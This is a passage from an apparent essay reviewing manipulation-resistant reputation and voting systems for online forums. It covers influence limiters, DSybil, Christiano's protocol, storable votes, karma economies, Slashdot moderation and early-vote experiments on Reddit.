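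In step 3, q is the prediction before the rater moved it. The error E(x) is (1 − x)² if the item turns out good and x² if it turns out bad. Every rater starts with R = c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the system must withstand and c is the total damage its designers will tolerate.

Suppose the prediction is 0.5 and a rater with a reputation of 0.1 says 0.9. The rater's influence is 0.1, so the prediction moves a tenth of the way, to 0.54. If the item turns out good, the old prediction had an error of 0.25 and the rater's had an error of 0.01. The rater gains 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.024, and their reputation rises to 0.124. If the item turns out bad, the errors are 0.25 and 0.81. The rater then loses 0.1 × 0.56 = 0.056, and their reputation falls to 0.044.

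Raters gain nothing on average by exaggerating. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, which means that people get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. In the version that Loiseau presents, someone who believes the probability is b but announces p has an expected score of

1 − b + b² − (p − b)²

The last term penalizes any gap between what a rater believes and what they announce. A rater whose belief is 0.7 expects a score of 0.79 from announcing 0.7 and 0.75 from announcing 0.9.

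The damage bound follows from steps 2 and 3. Because squared error curves upwards, moving a tenth of the way towards a wrong prediction adds at most a tenth of the error the full move would add. In the example with the bad item, the prediction's error rises by 0.042, from 0.25 to about 0.29, and the rater loses 0.056 of reputation. A rater always loses at least as much reputation as the damage they do, and gains no more than the improvement they bring. Since reputation starts at c/n and can't fall below zero, an account's total damage can exceed its total improvement by at most c/n. An attacker with n accounts can therefore do at most c of net damage over all items, however long the system runs. Resnick and Sami point out in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* that the bound needs no assumption about how many raters are honest.

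The rule also limits early members' advantage in a way that the karma tables on LessWrong and the EA Forum do not. Influence stops rising at 1. A rater who starts at 0.001 and correctly rates items like the good one above multiplies their reputation by 1.24 each time, so they reach full influence after 33 ratings, whether they joined in the first month or the tenth year. Writing popular posts doesn't increase a rater's influence.

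However, reputation itself can keep growing past 1, and the surplus lets a veteran misbehave without immediately losing influence. Someone with a reputation of 5 could push eight bad items from 0.5 to 0.9 before dropping below full influence. The bound permits this because the veteran had already done more than enough good to offset the harm.

### What the protection costs honest raters

A new honest rater may know a lot, but the system discards most of that information until the rater has a track record. In the worked example, the rater's limited influence cut the error only from 0.25 to 0.21, while full influence would have cut it to 0.01. Resnick and Sami proved that the total information discarded from an honest rater, over all the items they rate, is at most on the order of log(n/c).

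Because of the logarithm, the wait for full influence grows much more slowly than the number of fake accounts the system can withstand. With c = 1, withstanding a thousand fake accounts means starting everyone at 0.001, and withstanding a million means starting them at 0.000001. The number of consecutive correct ratings needed for full influence roughly doubles, from 33 to 65.

These figures assume a rater who is never wrong. A rater who predicts with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time occasionally loses a lot of influence, so going from 0.001 to full influence typically takes about 60 ratings. On a site where most people vote rarely, many honest members would never reach full influence.

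Resnick and Sami also proved that no algorithm can avoid this loss of information. Any system that is robust in their sense must, in the worst case, discard information on the order of log(n/c) from each honest rater. Their proof considers attackers who guess at random. If a thousand accounts each toss a coin to rate ten items, about one of them will get all ten right by luck. With a million accounts, about one will have a perfect record after twenty items. A system that trusts perfect records sooner than that will trust some lucky guessers, because it can't distinguish them from experts. A system that could withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts would therefore have to ignore honest raters altogether.

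### DSybil: each reader learns whom to trust

*DSybil*, by Yu, Shi and colleagues, gives a similar guarantee for sites where readers pick from a daily supply of items, such as the news site Digg. The algorithm keeps a separate set of trust scores for each reader. In each round, the reader consumes one item and reports whether it was good. Other people can only vote for an item, not against it, and the paper proves that negative votes can't reduce the number of bad recommendations in this setting.

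Every account starts with zero trust. If the voters for some item have a combined trust of at least 1, DSybil recommends such an item. Otherwise it picks one at random. It then updates trust according to Alice's verdict:

- If the item was good and its voters had a combined trust below 1, voters with zero trust share 0.5 equally among themselves, and then the trust of everyone who voted for the item doubles.
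- If the item was bad, the trust of everyone who voted for it halves.
- If the item was good and its voters already had a combined trust of 1 or more, nothing changes.

Suppose Alice likes a randomly chosen story that five unknown accounts voted for. Each account receives 0.1 trust, which doubles to 0.2. When the same five vote for another story, their combined trust is 1, which is enough for DSybil to recommend it. Each account drops back to 0.1 if that story is bad, but gains nothing if it's good, because the five already had enough trust to get it recommended.

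DSybil's last rule gives no trust for correct votes that weren't needed. It counters a common trick in which an attacker builds a good record by voting for stories that are certain to be popular, then uses the trust to promote bad ones. A trial period doesn't prevent this, since the attacker can cast ten correct votes, pass the trial and cheat immediately afterwards. The rule also stops some honest voters from gaining trust, and Yu and colleagues had to include attacks that exploit this in their proof.

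Their guarantee depends on how many like-minded voters it takes to find most of the good items. Let D be the smallest number of honest people with Alice's taste whose votes together cover a fraction f of the good items. Let p be the minimum share of good items in each round, and let M and W be the largest numbers of fake and honest voters on any one item. Then the expected number of bad items Alice ever consumes is at most

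(1 + 2p) ÷ (p · f) × D × log₂(4(W + M))

with the logarithm rounded up. Suppose D is 5, p is 0.5, f is 0.6 and W is 1,000. With 100,000 fake voters on each item, the bound is about 630 bad items. With 10 billion, it is 1,200. Yu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do better than this by more than a constant factor.

The bound limits the number of fake voters on each item, but the attacker can create new accounts forever, since accounts that have never helped Alice have no trust. Resnick and Sami's impossibility result still applies, because the bound grows without limit as M does. To keep M finite, the paper proposes requiring every voting account to solve a one-minute computing puzzle each week once an item has too many votes. Casting 10 billion votes on one item would then require about a million hijacked computers.

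In a test of DSybil on a year of Digg data, with 10 billion fake voters on each item and an average of 1,239 honest ones, about 12% of recommendations were bad. The figure fell to 6% if the user had used DSybil for a day before the attack began, and to 4% after a month of use, because she had already found reliable voters.

DSybil works well on this kind of data because a few people vote on an enormous number of items, which keeps D small. The same imbalance that worries critics of heavy voters makes the guarantee strong. If activity were spread evenly, Alice would need many more guides and would have to learn to trust each one separately.

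The main practical obstacle is the amount of feedback DSybil needs. Molavi Kakhki and colleagues found that only 15% of users in their data from Yelp, a site for reviewing businesses, had written more than five reviews. Most users would not have given the algorithm enough feedback, unless the site could infer their opinions from other behaviour, such as time spent on a page. DSybil also treats items as either good or bad, with nothing in between.

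### Christiano's protocol: a guarantee for every group

While DSybil protects one reader at a time, *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) gives a guarantee to every group of honest users at once, including groups with opposite tastes. In each round of the model, two users meet and decide whether to interact. If both agree, each receives a payoff between −ρ and ρ and learns only their own payoff. One of the two can also represent a film, an article or a shop, modeled as a user who always agrees and receives zero.

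Christiano compares a group's results with what its members would have earned if they had known one another from the start and had interacted only among themselves. With N users and T rounds, the protocol guarantees that

the group's total payoff ≥ the comparison payoff − O(ρ · (N · T²)^(1/3))

where O(…) means "at most a constant times". This holds in expectation, whatever the other users do. Writing k for T/N, the number of rounds per user, each additional dishonest user costs the honest ones at most something of the order of ρ · k^(2/3) in total. Leaving out the constant and setting ρ to 1, that is 100 when k is 1,000 and 400 when k is 8,000. The loss per round falls from 0.1 to 0.05, so halving it takes eight times as much experience. Christiano also proved that every protocol must lose at least something of the order of k^(1/2) per dishonest user, because honest users need that much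 experience to identify them.

The protocol's core is a table that gives, for each pair of users, the probability P that they should interact. All the probabilities start at 1. After each round, a learning algorithm chooses a "cut" C and a "join" J for every pair, and the table changes to

new P = P − C · P + J · (1 − P)

If a pair has P = 0.8, a cut of 0.1 lowers P to 0.72, while a join of 0.1 raises it to 0.82. The proof is by contradiction. If some honest group did much worse than its comparison payoff, then one fixed adjustment, joining the group's members to each other and cutting them off from outsiders, would have improved the results substantially. The learning algorithm guarantees that no fixed adjustment of this kind could have helped much, so the group can't have done that badly.

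Christiano assumes that users have verifiable identities, for which digital signatures are enough. This prevents one user from posing as another, but it doesn't stop a person from opening many accounts. The bound on the loss per honest user doesn't depend on the size of the community, but it is inversely proportional to the share of users who are honest. If an attacker floods a site with fake accounts until that share falls from a half to a hundredth, the bound becomes 50 times worse.

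Other features of the model fit a forum less well. The protocol filters proposed interactions and doesn't rank them, so it can help a reader decide whether to open an article but not which of a hundred articles is best. It also needs repeated experience of the same users or items, and a post that few people read provides very little. A forum would therefore probably do better to apply the protocol to authors than to individual posts. Christiano also notes that honest users might gain by departing from the protocol, so the result depends on their willingness to follow it.

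### When equal weights are best

These algorithms give weight to people whose past opinions proved accurate or useful. On the few forums that weight votes by karma, such as LessWrong and the EA Forum, a member's weight mainly reflects how much others liked that member's posts and comments. *Perceptions and Truth* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2013) shows that weighting by the wrong kind of reputation is worse than not weighting at all.

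In their model, several people each estimate the quality of the same thing, and their estimates are correct on average but contain random errors. The system takes a weighted average. If all the raters are equally accurate, any unequal weights increase the error, because the average relies too heavily on a few people's mistakes. Suppose ten raters are equally accurate, but one has a weight of 9 and the others have a weight of 1. The weighted average is then only as precise as a plain average of 3.6 raters:

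(sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights) = 18² ÷ 90 = 3.6

Unequal weights help if they favour people whose errors are smaller. Giving one rater a weight of 9 improves on a plain average only if that rater's typical error is less than about half of everyone else's.

The hypothetical forum with ten nine-point voters and ninety one-point voters gained from weighting because the ten were better judges. If all 100 members instead pick the better post 60% of the time, that post wins about 98% of the time under plain voting and about 89% with the weights. The same weight rule can improve or worsen a ranking, depending on whether the members with heavy votes are better at judging posts.

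Naghizadeh and Liu conclude that more reputable users should have more weight only if their observations are more accurate, which "may or may not be the case". A good writer on a subject may well be a good judge of other people's writing on it. But karma also rises with the number of posts and the size of the audience, and neither makes a member's votes more accurate. If a site has an independent measure of quality, it could check by comparing the votes of high-karma and low-karma members against it.

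### When nobody reveals the right answer

The influence limiter, DSybil and Christiano's protocol all learn from a signal that arrives after the vote. In DSybil, that signal is Alice's own verdict, which is the right standard if the aim is to please Alice. A forum with a single front page has no equivalent signal, and most comments about politics or ethics will never face a later test that could provide one.

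If the signal were the post's final score, raters would gain reputation by predicting the votes of people who already have influence, much as the agents in Johnson's simulation gained it by voting with the weighted majority. The damage bound would still hold, but "damage" would mean moving the prediction away from the final score, even if that score was wrong.

Peer prediction is meant to reward honesty without any outside signal, by scoring each rater against another rater's report. Simply rewarding agreement would not work, as an example from Loiseau shows. A product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. Buyers have a good experience 85% of the time if its quality is high and 45% of the time if it is low. A buyer who has a bad experience should still think there is a 54% chance that the next buyer will have a good one. If the site rewards agreement, that buyer does better by reporting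 a good experience.

Peer prediction corrects for this. The site uses each rater's report to forecast the next buyer's report, and rewards the rater according to how accurate the forecast is. A report of "bad" implies a 54% chance that the next report is good, and a report of "good" implies 71%. The rater's score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the next buyer's report. If the next buyer is honest, a disappointed buyer has a higher expected score from telling the truth (−0.69) than from lying (−0.76).

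However, honest raters in this example score −0.63 on average, while raters who all agree to always report "good" would each score −0.34. Loiseau acknowledges that everyone reporting "good" is also an equilibrium, meaning that no rater gains by deviating alone, but considers it less likely. It seems quite plausible on a forum where members know one another and exchange favours. The method also requires everyone to agree on the initial probabilities, which nobody has measured for forum posts.

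In Prost's design for scientific publishing, reviewers stake some of their reputation on an assessment, and later evidence determines whether they keep it. In Prost's simulations, evidence was seldom available, so criticism was rarely settled. This is a serious problem for any site that hopes to weight critics by accuracy, even in a field where people eventually test many claims. The simulations also ranked each account by its weakest reputation signal. This made networks of fake accounts lose rank once they manipulated on any scale, but it also made the rank of honest accounts follow quality less closely.

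### Being right before others

The influence limiter rewards improvements to the current prediction, so a correct rating gains no reputation if someone with full influence has already given the same rating. This prevents a fake account from gaining reputation by copying a trusted rater, but it also slows honest newcomers. If a veteran reaches every good item first and moves the prediction from 0.5 to 0.9, a newcomer who says 0.9 gains nothing. A newcomer who says 0.95 gains only 0.75% in reputation each time. From a starting reputation of 0.001, reaching full influence would take more than 900 correct ratings instead of 33.

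The cap on influence therefore doesn't guarantee that newcomers catch up. Newcomers can gain influence by rating items that veterans haven't reached, or by disagreeing with veterans and being right. Frequent visitors have far more chances to find unrated items. DSybil has a similar effect, because new voters gain no trust from items that trusted voters already support. In both systems the reader may lose little, since the veterans' ratings are good. The damage bounds cover only the quality of recommendations, so a site with three accurate raters and a thousand ignored ones would satisfy them.

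Rewarding early votes also helps some attackers. Yu and colleagues point out that if the first voters for an item gain the most trust, fake accounts can rush to vote for items that will obviously become popular. Under the influence limiter, these votes earn reputation because they improve the prediction when they arrive, even though honest raters would soon have supplied the same information. The attacker can then use that reputation to promote bad items. The bound on net damage still holds because the attacker's earlier improvements offset the harm.

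The bound misses this because it counts only the immediate effect of each rating. Kutty and Sami (2011), in *Bounded-Regret Sequential Learning using Prediction Markets*, compare the system's predictions with those of an ideal system that knows which raters are honest, and prove a limit on the gap even if attackers plan ahead. But the proof needs more than a single reader's verdict. After each item, the system must learn the underlying probabilities, such as the share of all readers who would like it, and few forums could supply that information.

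### Sincere groups with a shared bias

A group of honest people can distort a ranking without any fake accounts if they share a preference and the site treats that preference as the truth. Suppose a forum uses the influence limiter and takes later readers' verdict as its signal of quality, and most of those readers belong to a group that likes a certain style of post. The readers then approve of five posts in that style, all bad by an independent test.

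Suppose two raters both start with a reputation of 0.1, and the prediction is 0.5 whenever either of them rates. One belongs to the group and rates every post 0.9. The other correctly thinks the posts are bad and rates them 0.1. After five posts, the group member's reputation has risen to 0.29, the other rater's has fallen below 0.002, and the group member has done no damage by the algorithm's measure.

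Nobody in this example lied or coordinated, so defences against false identities would not detect the bias. The rule that rewards accuracy strengthened the bias because it measured accuracy against the group's own verdict. An outside test of quality, where one exists, would correct this. Separate recommendations for each reader would also help, since readers outside the group could follow raters who share their standards. Christiano's guarantee protects a minority in this second way, by giving each group results suited to its own members. A site that shows everyone the same front page cannot do this.

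## Votes that are earned and spent: models, laboratory tests and Slashdot

The influence limiter and DSybil both need a verdict on each item before they can determine whose votes deserve weight, but spendable votes don't. Members have a limited balance, so they have to decide which posts are worth a vote, whereas LessWrong members can cast strong votes without using anything up. A limited balance can show how much people care about a result, but not whether they are right. How it affects early members depends mostly on where new votes come from.

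### Saving votes for what matters most

In *Storable votes*, Casella (2005) studied a committee that meets regularly, such as the European Central Bank council that sets interest rates. Each member receives one vote per meeting and can cast it or save it for a later meeting. The side with more votes wins.

The benefit of casting an extra vote today is the increase in the chance of winning, multiplied by how much the member cares about today's decision. The extra vote also reduces the member's later influence, by an amount that doesn't depend on how much they care today. Caring more about today's decision is therefore never a reason to cast fewer votes. Casella's simplest case has two members and two meetings, and the strength of a preference is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each member should then vote at the first meeting only if the decision matters to them at least 0.5,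 the average.

In *An experimental study of storable votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006) used a version in which members have one regular vote for every decision and a stock of bonus votes to add when they like. Suppose three moderators with two bonus votes each decide whether to pin each of two posts. The table shows how much each decision matters to each moderator, on a scale up to 100, and how many votes they cast.

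| | First post | Votes | Second post | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | against, 20 | 1 | for, 90 | 3 |
| Omar | for, 80 | 3 | against, 30 | 1 |
| Pia | for, 70 | 3 | against, 20 | 1 |

Under plain voting, the moderators would pin the first post and reject the second, both by two votes to one. With bonus votes, they would pin both, the first by 6 to 1 and the second by 3 to 2. Nora wins the second decision because she saved both bonus votes while the others spent theirs on the first. If she had cast two votes each time, the second decision would have been a tie. The decisions are worth a total of 200 to the people who got their way under plain voting, and 240 with bonus votes.

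Saved votes can also make the result worse. If the second post had mattered only 10 to Nora, she would still have cast all three votes, because they are worthless after the last decision. The total would have been 160 instead of 200. With three voters and two decisions, such cases outweigh those where saved votes help. Casella and colleagues measured results on a scale where 0% means tossing a coin whenever people disagree, and 100% means always choosing the side that cares more in total. If all three voters behave as in the example, spending both bonus votes on anything above 50 and none on anything below, they can expect to score 80.4%, compared with 85.7% under plain voting.

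Larger groups can do better. With six voters and two decisions, storable votes should score 86.5% and plain voting 80.8%, partly because plain voting often ties in an even-numbered group. Casella also found that storable votes tend to do better when there are more decisions. That suits a forum, which has no final post on which everyone spends their remaining votes.

The calculations assume that people work out exactly when to spend, which is difficult. Casella and colleagues tested this with 182 students in their main sessions at Caltech and UCLA. The students voted in groups of two, three or six on series of two or three decisions, usually 30 series per session. A computer told them how much each decision was worth to them, and they earned that amount if it went their way. Few found the theory's exact thresholds, but nearly all cast more votes when more was at stake. That was enough for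 the groups' results to match the predictions almost perfectly, including in groups of three, where the predicted gain was zero.

Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2005) point out in *Minorities and Storable Votes* that with storable votes, a minority can win occasionally by concentrating its votes on the issues it considers most important. On a forum where one camp has 20% of the members, its opponents would outvote it on every post if votes were unlimited, but not if they had to spread a limited supply over everything they disliked. A clique that cares only about promoting its own posts would benefit in the same way.

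### Paying votes back into circulation

Members who run out of stored votes have to wait for the site to issue more, whereas karma economies redistribute what people spend. "Karma" here means a currency that people can't buy or trade, not a running total of up-votes. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a highway with priority lanes. Drivers bid karma each day for a place in those lanes. The highest bidders get in and pay, and at the end of the day the system shares out their payments among the drivers, so those who stayed in the slow lanes have more to bid next time.

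Person i's balance k changes from one round to the next as follows:

k_i(t + 1) = k_i(t) − p_i(t) + r_i(t)

Here p is what a person pays and r is what they receive when the system shares out the payments. Since the system pays out everything it collects, total karma stays fixed. Suppose 20 people have 9 karma each and compete in ten pairs, and every winner pays 3. The system collects 30 karma and gives each person 1.5. Winners now have 7.5 each and losers 10.5, and the total is still 180.

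The equation for Casella's original scheme, where x is the number of votes cast, is

k_i(t + 1) = k_i(t) − x_i(t) + 1

Spent votes disappear, and everyone receives a new one regardless of how many votes others have spent. If a forum with 1,000 members gave each of them a vote a day and they saved half, they would have 182,500 votes in reserve after a year, while a newcomer would start with one. In a karma economy the total can't grow, although savers can hold a larger share of it. Steemit instead lets each member's voting power regrow after use.

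*A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022) models a large population whose members repeatedly meet in random pairs and bid for a resource. In one test, a tenth of the population had an urgent need 50% of the time, and the rest had one 10% of the time. The often-urgent group won 44% of their contests, and the others won 51%. If a planner who could see everyone's needs had always served the more urgent person, the often-urgent group would have won 68%. People who treat everything as urgent therefore gain no extra influence, unlike a LessWrong member who uses strong votes on everything.

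When half the simulated population cared much more about the future than the other half, the patient half bid slightly less, accumulated far more karma and won somewhat more often. A tax of 0.005 × k² on a karma balance of k, with the proceeds shared equally, evened this out. It takes 5% of a balance of 10 and 20% of a balance of 40, whereas the decay rules discussed earlier take the same fraction from everyone.

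### A laboratory test with 400 people

Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, tested a karma economy on 400 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The participants played in 20 groups of 20 for 50 rounds. Each began with 9 karma and could hold at most 18. In each round, the software paired people at random and privately told each person how many points winning would be worth. The higher bidder won the points and paid the bid in karma, which the software shared among the whole group. Participants' pay depended on their points.

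The experiment had four treatments with five groups each. In two treatments, winning was worth 5 points half the time and 1 point otherwise. In the other two, it was worth 9 points a quarter of the time and 1 point otherwise. Within each pair, one treatment let people bid any amount they had, and the other let them bid only nothing or half their balance. The researchers compared the points each group won with the points it could expect if a coin toss decided every contest.

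| Value of an urgent round | Permitted bids | Average gain over coin tosses | Range across groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points, half the time | nothing or half | 5.1% | 2.1% to 9.7% |
| 5 points, half the time | any amount | 5.4% | 0.8% to 9.1% |
| 9 points, a quarter of the time | nothing or half | 10.7% | 3.3% to 17.3% |
| 9 points, a quarter of the time | any amount | 8.3% | −0.9% to 13.5% |

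Nineteen of the 20 groups gained, but they fell far short of what was possible. Always giving the points to the person with the more urgent need would have brought gains of about 33% in the first two treatments and 50% in the others. People's main mistake was bidding too much when little was at stake. Practice or training may help. In another test with 28 graduate students from a game theory class, the median gain was 37%, compared with 13% for the online participants in the same treatment.

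The researchers ranked participants by their results and compared each tenth with the corresponding tenth under coin tosses. The top nine tenths did better with karma. In the third-lowest tenth, for example, the typical participant scored 2% below the expected coin-toss score, while bad luck left the corresponding tenth under coin tosses 13% below it. The lowest tenth did worse with karma, typically falling 52% short, compared with 34% under coin tosses. It contained most of the 23 people who had stopped playing and for whom the software bid zero. Without them, the lowest tenth did about as well as under coin tosses.

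### From road lanes to front pages

Some of these results probably apply to forums. In both experiments, inexperienced people spent more when more was at stake. The simpler bidding scheme also worked about as well as the full one, so a forum might need only one button that spends a fixed share of a member's balance.

A karma economy can also give newcomers karma without established members' approval. In the example with 20 people, someone who arrives with nothing and bids nothing receives 1.5 karma a round, and has the standard 9 after six rounds. However, every fake account would receive the same karma, so a forum would need a reliable way to tell people apart before it could share out votes equally. Neither experiment tested what happens to latecomers, since everyone in a group started at the same time with the same balance.

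The largest difference is that a driver who pays for a priority lane gets a faster journey, while a reader who spends a vote on a good post mainly helps other readers. A member with few votes therefore has reason to save them for friends' posts or a favourite cause and leave the routine sorting to others. People also tend to save limited supplies for emergencies that never come. Too few people vote on most sites already, and having to think about a budget before each click would discourage some of those who do.

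When participants in the karma experiment stopped playing, their balances rose to the limit of 18, and the software then gave their shares to the other participants. The same rule would create another problem on a forum, where most readers rarely vote, because it would give most of the votes to the most active members.

Bids also reveal how strongly people want something. This is useful with drivers, because only the driver knows how urgent the journey is, but the quality of a post doesn't depend on how strongly a voter feels about it. If a member spends 50 votes on a wrong answer to a factual question, the answer is still wrong. Spendable votes are therefore better suited to questions of preference, such as what a community wants to discuss.

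The people in the karma experiment met anonymous opponents at random, so they could not exchange favours, but forum members can see who wrote a post and reward that person later.

### Slashdot's expiring points

Slashdot had used spendable votes for years before these experiments, and its rules dealt with some of these problems. In *Slash(dot) and Burn*, Lampe and Resnick (2004) described the system as it worked in 2003 and analysed two months of its records. Each comment had a score between −1 and 5. Readers with high karma could become moderators, who received five points at a time and had three days to use them. Each point raised or lowered a comment's score by 1, and the moderator had to choose a label such as "Insightful" or "Troll".

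Slashdot's moderation points expired, so moderators couldn't hoard them, and a moderator with very high karma received the same five points in a batch as one who had just qualified. The site issued points in proportion to the number of comments, so they remained scarce as it grew. Members didn't collect the points that others spent on their comments. Good comments raised a member's karma, as did reading and moderating.

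Other members then reviewed the moderators' decisions, a process Slashdot called meta-moderation. The reviewers saw a comment and the label a moderator had given it, and judged whether the label was fair. Moderators could lose their eligibility if reviewers often judged their decisions unfair.

The Slashdot records run from 31 May to 30 July 2003 and contain 489,948 comments, 293,608 moderations and 1,576,937 reviews. More than 24,000 people moderated, typically seven times each. Paid staff had unlimited points but made only 2.4% of the moderations. Nobody else moderated more than 164 times, or about one in every 1,800 moderations. About a third of moderators didn't post any comments in those two months, so the system also gave influence to people who mostly read.

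Reviewers agreed with 92% of the decisions they saw, including 94% of up-votes but only 77% of down-votes. Only about 2% of moderators had more than half of their reviews go against them. This is good evidence that the moderators applied standards that other members shared, but much weaker evidence that those standards were right, because the reviewers came from the same community and could have the same biases. Since dissenters risked losing their eligibility, the system may also have preserved those biases. Lampe and Resnick suggested asking a random sample of users what score each comment deserved, which would at least have brought in the wider membership.

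Because the supply of points was limited, only 28% of comments received any moderation, and almost half of those were moderated only once. Moderation was also slow. Half of the comments in a typical discussion appeared within three hours of the story, but more than 40% of the comments that reached a score of 4 took about three hours or longer to do so. Giving early moderators heavier votes would have sped up moderation, but Lampe and Resnick warned that it would also have given those people more power and caused more errors.

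When at least two thirds of reviewers considered a vote unfair, another moderator reversed it only 34% of the time for up-votes and 40% of the time for down-votes.

Moderators also neglected comments that came late in a discussion. They rated 59% of the first fifth of comments on a story and 7% of the last fifth. Quality can't explain the whole gap, although later comments may have been worse on average. Even among rated comments, the median wait for a rating was 22 minutes for early ones and 288 minutes for late ones, which suggests that fewer moderators were looking at the late ones.

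Slashdot also gave established members an advantage as authors. Comments normally started with a score of 1. Those by members with especially high karma could start at 2 and those by members with very low karma at −1, while anonymous comments started at 0. By default, readers saw top-level comments in full only if they scored at least 1, and replies only if they scored at least 4. Moderators could use the same filters, so they might never see a comment that started low.

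| Starting score | Received any moderation | Finished at 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 9% | 0.6% |
| 0 | 25% | 1.9% |
| 1 | 29% | 7.3% |
| 2 | 30% | 15.7% |

These differences may partly reflect quality, since authors with high karma may write better comments. A comment that starts at 2 also needs fewer up-votes to reach 4. When Lampe and Resnick controlled for karma, length, timing and position in the thread, each extra starting point was associated with 1.08 extra points in the final score. Moderators therefore seem to have left the head start in place and added little to it. Lampe and Resnick didn't record when members had joined, so their study can't show whether early members were more likely to have the bonus than equally good later ones. They also didn't compare Slashdot with a similar site that used plain voting.

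### Earning votes from one another

Slashdot created the points itself and gave them to readers it selected. Forum users have proposed several systems in which members would earn spendable votes from one another. Such systems are much easier to exploit.

In one proposal, every post or comment with a positive score earns its author one vote a week. Suppose two equally good members each write one well-received post a week, and one joined five years before the other. After the newcomer's first year, the veteran has 312 posts earning votes and the newcomer has 52, so the veteran can spend six times as many votes. The proposal's suggested fix is to stop awarding votes for a post after a month. Both members then earn four votes a week once they have been posting for a month. The veteran's only remaining advantage is whatever they have saved from the 1,000 or so votes they earned before the newcomer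 arrived, and an expiry date on votes would remove that too.

If a post earns a vote a week for a month, someone who votes for it through a second account spends one vote and gets back four. Supporters of this kind of system argue that it discourages people from voting for themselves this way because they would spend one vote to earn one, but that assumes each post earns only one vote. The ledger below shows the result for someone with two accounts who starts with eight votes. In each round, one account spends all its votes on the other's posts, one vote per post.

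| Votes returned for each vote spent | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Up-votes given to own posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 14 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 | 168 |

If each vote returns four, the balance grows to 512 in about three months, as long as the owner keeps producing posts to vote for. A return of exactly one stops the growth, but self-promotion is still free. The owner can keep passing the same eight votes back and forth, and each pass lifts eight more posts. Only a return below one makes the votes run out. If each vote returns a fraction r of its cost, someone who starts with B votes can give their own posts at most

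B ÷ (1 − r)

up-votes, which is 16 when B is 8 and r is 0.5.

The weekly payment also rewards this behaviour more than honest voting, because authors earn four votes for each post with a positive score, however high the score. When ten readers up-vote one excellent post, they spend ten votes and its author earns four. When a clique gives one vote to each of ten mediocre posts by its members, it spends ten votes and earns 40. Basing the payment on the number of votes received would remove this difference.

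A simpler idea is to limit only down-votes, for example by allowing one for every two up-votes a member casts. But if up-votes remain unlimited, a member who wants to attack a rival can earn a down-vote by up-voting two friends.

*Forum Proposal*, a LessWrong post, suggests letting members give away some of their own karma, such as 50 points for an especially helpful comment. To discourage mutual up-voting, it considers deducting two points from the giver for every one the recipient gets. The post's author had nearly 10,000 karma, enough for about 200 gifts of 50 points, or about 100 at the two-for-one rate. A new member would have nothing to give. The proposal would therefore let veterans spend their existing advantage, though they would permanently lose any points they spent.

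The higher rate wouldn't stop mutual up-voting, because ordinary votes on LessWrong would still create karma without taking any from the voter. A member who gives a friend 50 points at the one-for-one rate could recover them from seven strong votes worth 8 points each, and recovering 100 points would take thirteen. One commenter noticed this problem and suggested keeping the karma that members spend on up-votes separate from the karma they transfer.

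Transfers would also weaken LessWrong's defence against fake accounts. According to the post, a banned member who moved karma to a second account at the higher rate would keep only half of it. But vote weight rises so slowly with karma that dropping from 10,000 points to 5,000 reduces a strong vote only from 9 points to 8. Splitting the karma among many accounts would do more damage. At the one-for-one rate, 10,000 points would supply 40 accounts with 250 each, and their strong votes would be worth 160 points in total. At the higher rate, the same karma would supply 20 such accounts, with strong votes worth 80 points in total. The proposal relies on moderators to notice suspicious gifts, and it would bar restricted accounts from making them.

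Another proposal would divide karma into "static" karma, a lasting record of how others had rated a member's work, and "dynamic" karma, voting power that members use up. A veteran's reputation could then remain visible without giving each of their votes more weight. But if members received dynamic karma in proportion to their static karma, someone with ten times as much static karma would still have ten times as many votes to cast. Giving the same allowance to everyone above a modest threshold, like Slashdot's five points, avoids this.

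The rules for passing on dynamic karma would matter just as much. Suppose moderators issue it, and each vote passes a fraction r of the karma spent on it to the author. Moderators then cast half of all votes when r is 0.5 but only a tenth when r is 0.9, and the rest are cast by people they voted for, people those people voted for, and so on. A higher r reduces the moderators' dominance, but it also helps cliques that up-vote each other. A clique that starts with eight votes could give its own posts 80 up-votes when r is 0.9, compared with 16 when r is 0.5. At any value of r, a group that nobody in this chain votes for would have no votes to cast, however good its posts were.

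Newcomers face the same difficulty whenever members can get votes to spend only from other members, because newcomers can't vote until somebody with votes approves of them. A starting allowance of votes would help, but fake accounts would receive it too. Slashdot required new members to build up karma before they could moderate, which slowed both attackers and honest newcomers.

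## Plain up- and down-votes: field experiments and the record of Digg and Reddit

Weighting votes and limiting balances makes a site more complicated, so it is only worth doing if it works better than plain voting. Under plain voting, where every vote counts the same, one early vote can still change a post's final score, and a few very active members can strongly influence what reaches the front page.

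### One extra vote

Posts that collect up-votes early may finish with high scores because they are good, so two research teams assigned early votes at random. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor did this on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. Between December 2010 and May 2011, they gave some new comments an up-vote as soon as they appeared, gave others a down-vote and left the rest alone.

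The next person to see a comment given an extra up-vote was 32% more likely to up-vote it than the next person to see an untouched one, and the up-voted comments finished with scores 25% higher on average. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, the 101,281 comments received 308,515 later ratings, or about three each, so the average gain was less than one point. However, MIT News reports that comments with the extra vote were also 30% more likely to end up with a very high score.

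The random down-votes had no lasting effect on average. They attracted more down-votes, but also up-votes from readers who apparently wanted to correct an unfair score, and the two cancelled out. But only 1,942 comments received a random down-vote, so the experiment could have missed a small net loss.

*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* reports two experiments that Glenski and Weninger ran on Reddit from September 2013 to January 2014. Every two minutes, a program picked the newest post on the site and randomly assigned it an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote. A second program did the same with the newest comment on whichever post was rising fastest. The programs cast each vote after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later they recorded the final scores, and the researchers subtracted their own votes before comparing the groups.

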